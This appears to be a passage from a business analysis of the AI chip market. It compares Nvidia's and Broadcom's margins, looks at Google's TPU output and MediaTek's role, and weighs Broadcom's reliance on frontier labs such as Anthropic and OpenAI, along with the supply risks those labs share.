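The large cloud companies are powerful customers for every chip supplier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they have not forced Nvidia to accept lower margins. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the autumn, up from 73.4% a year earlier. The margin of Broadcom's chip division, by contrast, is expected to be 66%, down from about 68%.

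Both companies buy high-bandwidth memory in the same tight market, so this contrast suggests that Nvidia has more pricing power. It doesn't prove that customers are forcing Broadcom to lower its prices, because XPUs have always had lower margins than its other chips and now make up more of its sales. A falling margin on XPUs themselves would be better evidence, but Broadcom doesn't publish that figure.

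Growth in Google's chip production could hide such pressure for some time. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* says that output would put Google in the same range as Nvidia's projected shipments. If Google means 15 million a year and MediaTek makes five million of them, in line with Counterpoint's forecast, Broadcom could still make as many as 10 million a year, about three times its rate in the summer of 2026. It could therefore lose a third of Google's business and still sell far more TPUs than it does now.

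Futurum's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* argues that Broadcom now depends less on a single TPU relationship because it has several frontier AI customers. However, Broadcom's customers have diversified more than its chips. About two-thirds of the roughly 30 gigawatts planned for 2027 and 2028 will run on TPUs, with Anthropic accounting for 15 gigawatts and Google for perhaps another five. If Google gave MediaTek the design that Anthropic also wanted to use, Broadcom could lose orders from both Google and Anthropic.

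### Rival labs with one supplier

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compete to build the best AI models, and all four rely on Broadcom for custom chips. Burke also lists Elon Musk's xAI among Broadcom's design customers, though Broadcom has not confirmed it.

AI labs that rely on Broadcom share some risks. Broadcom adapts the same families of circuits for different customers, so a flaw in one could delay several labs' chips at once. It also has to divide scarce wafers and substrates among its customers. Google and Anthropic use the same TPU, so Broadcom could send a finished chip to either company. It has a financial interest in the choice because it owns shares in Anthropic and has guaranteed much of the debt on Anthropic's chips. If Anthropic got too few chips to meet its revenue targets, Broadcom could lose money as a guarantor as well as a supplier.

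None of the four would have to shut down if Broadcom failed to deliver, because each has another source of chips. But nearly all of these alternatives also depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers. Competition between chip designers gives the labs better prices and more designs to choose from, but little protection against a shortage or a factory accident.

Broadcom depends just as heavily on the labs. Tan said in September that its six XPU customers were the source of the "vast majority" of demand for AI computing. Epoch, however, concluded in a May article that frontier labs did not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares could grow rapidly over the next few years. The two claims may not conflict, because Tan's group includes all of Google and Meta. But Epoch's finding suggests that Nvidia has a much wider market to fall back on if the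 labs cut their spending.

Broadcom depends on Anthropic and OpenAI growing very quickly. The two labs plan to install about 22 gigawatts of its hardware from 2026 to 2028. At the price of Anthropic's June lease, renting all of it would cost about $180 billion a year, before electricity, buildings or staff. At Tan's $30 billion per gigawatt, it would bring in about $670 billion a year, roughly ten times Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch expects that once the labs have taken a larger share of existing computing power, further growth on this scale would require an economic transformation.

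Broadcom could miss its forecast even if the labs kept expanding, because its sales depend on how much capacity they add each year. If its customers installed 10 gigawatts in 2027 and another 10 in 2028, instead of the 20 they plan for 2028, the total added since the start of 2027 would still double during 2028. But Broadcom's AI revenue would stay at about $115 billion, half its forecast for fiscal 2028.
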